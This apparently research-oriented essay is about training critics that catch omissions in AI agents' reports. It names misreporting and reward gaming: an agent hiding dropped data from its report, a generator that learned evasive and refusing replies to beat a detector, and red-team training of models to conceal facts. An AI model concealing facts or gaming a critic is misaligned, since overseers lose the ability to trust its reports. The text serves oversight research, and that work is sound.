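One text-only detector's F1, averaged across real and fake news, was 71.1% in English and 78.5% in Chinese. Adding the omission features raised these scores to 75.3% and 84.1%. The system also improved eight other detectors, including some that already used outside evidence.

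The researchers then removed the outside news and had a language model imagine what an item might have left out. The English score was 73.4% when the model guessed freely and 74.2% when it had a list of common types of omission to work from. Guided guesses therefore gave almost three-quarters of the improvement that real news had given:

(74.2 − 71.1) / (75.3 − 71.1) ≈ 74%

This might mean that models can guess useful omissions without a source, which would be encouraging for an overseer who has only the agent's report. But the researchers scored only the system's real-or-fake verdicts and didn't check whether it had named the right omission. The extra text may have helped in another way, such as by adding the language model's background knowledge about the event.

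Real news leaves things out too. A language model sorted a sample of 500 items in each language by type. False items more often left out comparisons and other people's views, while real ones more often simplified complex issues.

Newspapers don't usually cover agents' work, but an overseer could give the same task to several agents and compare their reports. If three agents report errors from the same two files and a fourth doesn't mention them, the overseer should ask the fourth about those files.

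### A training loop for an omission critic

A training procedure aimed directly at omissions could combine these lessons with the planted omissions that researchers already use for testing:

1. Collect agents' logs and reports, and repair each report until it contains every important fact in its log.
2. Make a copy of each repaired report with one or two of these facts removed, and keep the intact version as its twin.
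3. Show the critic one of the two versions without saying which, and ask what is missing.
4. Give the critic a reward for each removed fact it names, and charge it for each gap it invents.
5. Test the critic on unfamiliar tasks and on omissions that agents made themselves.

In the complaint-sorting example, the intact report would include a sentence saying that the agent dropped two files containing 100 complaints. The critic would be rewarded for asking about dropped data when that sentence was missing and penalized for asking when it was present. Without the intact report, a critic could get the full reward by asking about dropped data every time.

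The repair in step 1 is difficult, as Fox and colleagues found with medical notes. If the "intact" reports have real gaps, the critic will be penalized for correctly pointing them out. One precaution would be to check the log for each gap the critic is thought to have invented, and to drop the penalty if the omission is real.

Some omissions may also be too hard to learn from at first. The reinforcement learning in the X-ray experiment compared 16 attempts at the same image and learned nothing when all of them earned the same reward. For the two findings with the most useful signal, attempts differed in 42% to 48% of cases. For three others, including fractures, they differed in only 2% to 4%, and the trained models almost never marked the rarest findings. If a critic names a removed fact in 10% of its attempts, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed with probability:

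1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

If the critic names the fact in only 1% of attempts, the probability is about 15%. Training could therefore start with easier omissions, or with examples of good questions for it to imitate.

#### How large should the charge be?

The answer-key review figures show how much depends on the charge. With two words removed from each key, the 14-billion-parameter reviewer recovered 14.8% of them, or about 0.30 words per key, and added 1.18 unsupported words to each intact key. The 72-billion-parameter reviewer recovered 0.75 words and added 5.46. If each recovered word earns 1 and each false addition costs c, the larger reviewer scores higher when:

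0.75 − 5.46c > 0.296 − 1.18c

c < 0.454 / 4.28 ≈ 0.11

| Charge per false addition | 14B reviewer | 72B reviewer | Reviewer that adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.89 | 0 |

When the penalty for a false addition is above about 0.25, a reviewer that never adds anything scores higher than both critics. A penalty as large as the reward for a correct find could therefore teach critics like these to add nothing.

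The charge also determines how confident a critic should be before it names a gap. If the critic thinks there is a probability p that the gap is real, naming it pays on average when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a false alarm is 0.1, the critic should flag an omission when it is more than 9% confident; if the penalty is 1, the threshold rises to 50%. A penalty of 0.1 suits an overseer who would follow up as many as ten false leads to find one omission. That may be reasonable if the agent can answer each question in seconds, but not if a person has to investigate.

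The threshold of 0.11 rests on several assumptions:

- **Only false additions to intact keys cost anything.** If the reviewers make just as many on the shortened keys and pay for those too, the threshold falls to about 0.05.
- **Half the keys are incomplete.** If only one in ten were, and every false addition had a cost, the threshold would be about 0.01.
- **All removed words are equally valuable, and every addition missing from WordNet is wrong.** In an agent's report, some omissions matter far more than others.
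- **The reviewers don't change.** Training would alter both rates, so the calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours at the start, not what the critic would finally learn.

### Training an agent to hide things

Facts that researchers remove by hand may be easier to find than facts an agent is trying to hide. *Red-teaming*, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is a harder test. Researchers could train or prompt one model to hide facts, then train the critic on the reports that fool it. The closest experiments use errors instead of omissions.

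In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two copies of a small model play a game about mathematics. One copy, the "sneaky generator", changed a correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judged whether the step was correct. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The researchers also mixed in correct steps, so the critic couldn't win by rejecting everything. The table shows the critic's results on steps that people had labelled.

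| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% |
| After one round | 86.1% | 40.6% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% |

After the first round of training, the critic caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. After the second round, it was better than the original critic on both measures.

The game improved the critic only when the generator and critic were fairly evenly matched. In one version of the second round, the generator fooled the critic 13.2% of the time, and the critic's average score on another benchmark fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers then paired the generator with the earlier, weaker critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on those games raised the score to 77.7%.

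The researchers also had to make sure the generator's changes were real errors. They accepted a change only if another model usually solved the problem from the original step and never solved it from the altered one. When they left the generator's failures on this test out of its training, the share of its changes that passed fell from 21.5% before training to 12.1%.

An omission game would need a similar test of whether the hidden fact matters. For example, a model could read each version of the complaint-sorting report and decide whether the company should replace its old model. If the answer is yes for the shortened report and no for the full one, the missing fact matters.

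#### Winning by being evasive

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a generator to write answers that a source document didn't support, and a detector to catch them. If a is the share of ten attempts in which the detector caught the fault, the generator's basic reward was:

- 0 if a = 0;
- 1 − a otherwise.

This rule favours faults that are hard but possible to catch. An omission game could use it to discourage the hiding model from removing facts that no critic could notice are missing.

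The generator soon learned to earn the reward without doing the task, at first by writing truthful answers. The detector rarely flagged these, but if it wrongly flagged one in just one of ten attempts, the generator earned 0.9. So the researchers required the generator's answer to either omit the correct answer or mention a name that was in neither the question nor the document.

The generator then learned to write trivial or evasive replies and to refuse to answer. These replies passed the new test because they didn't contain the correct answer, and they made no false claim for the detector to catch. The researchers had to add a penalty of 1 for such replies.

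These evasive replies are the experiment's most important result for an omission critic. The researchers never asked the generator to evade questions, but it learned to because evasive replies easily got past a detector that looked for unsupported statements. A real agent could learn the same habit if its reward depends on a critic that checks only the statements in its report.

#### Keeping the habit out of working agents

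Training a model to hide facts could make it more likely to hide them in ordinary work. Onyame and colleagues found that training on general examples of honesty reduced deception in a simulated trading firm, so training in concealment might also carry over to new situations. The experiments on planted errors and unsupported answers didn't measure whether it does.

Some designs make the risk greater. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to play both attacker and defender in a game, with each side's reasoning hidden from the other. If researchers used this design for omissions, the model that learned to find hidden facts would also get practice at hiding them. Training a separate model to hide facts, and never using it for real work, would be safer. Prompting a model to hide facts is safer still because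 it doesn't change the model, but the model then won't get better at hiding as the critic improves.

The attacker in that game also rewrites harmless requests so that they look harmful, which teaches the defender not to refuse too much. In the same way, an omission game could usefully include complete reports that look incomplete, such as one that mentions the dropped files clearly but only briefly.

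Even without a hiding model, the critic's findings could teach a working agent to conceal more. *StepGap* (2026), which uses a checker's findings to train a model that answers questions in several steps, warns that penalising every contradiction the checker detects could teach the model to make vaguer claims that the checker can't reject. The method therefore gives a small reward of 0.05 when the checker detects a contradiction, and a further reward if the model then makes the right repair. A step with no gap earns 0.20.

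An agent's reward could follow the same pattern. The complaint-sorting agent would earn the most for mentioning the dropped files in its report, less for admitting the omission when the critic asks, and nothing for an evasive answer. If the agent lost as much reward for admitting the omission as for being caught in a lie, it would have little reason to answer honestly.
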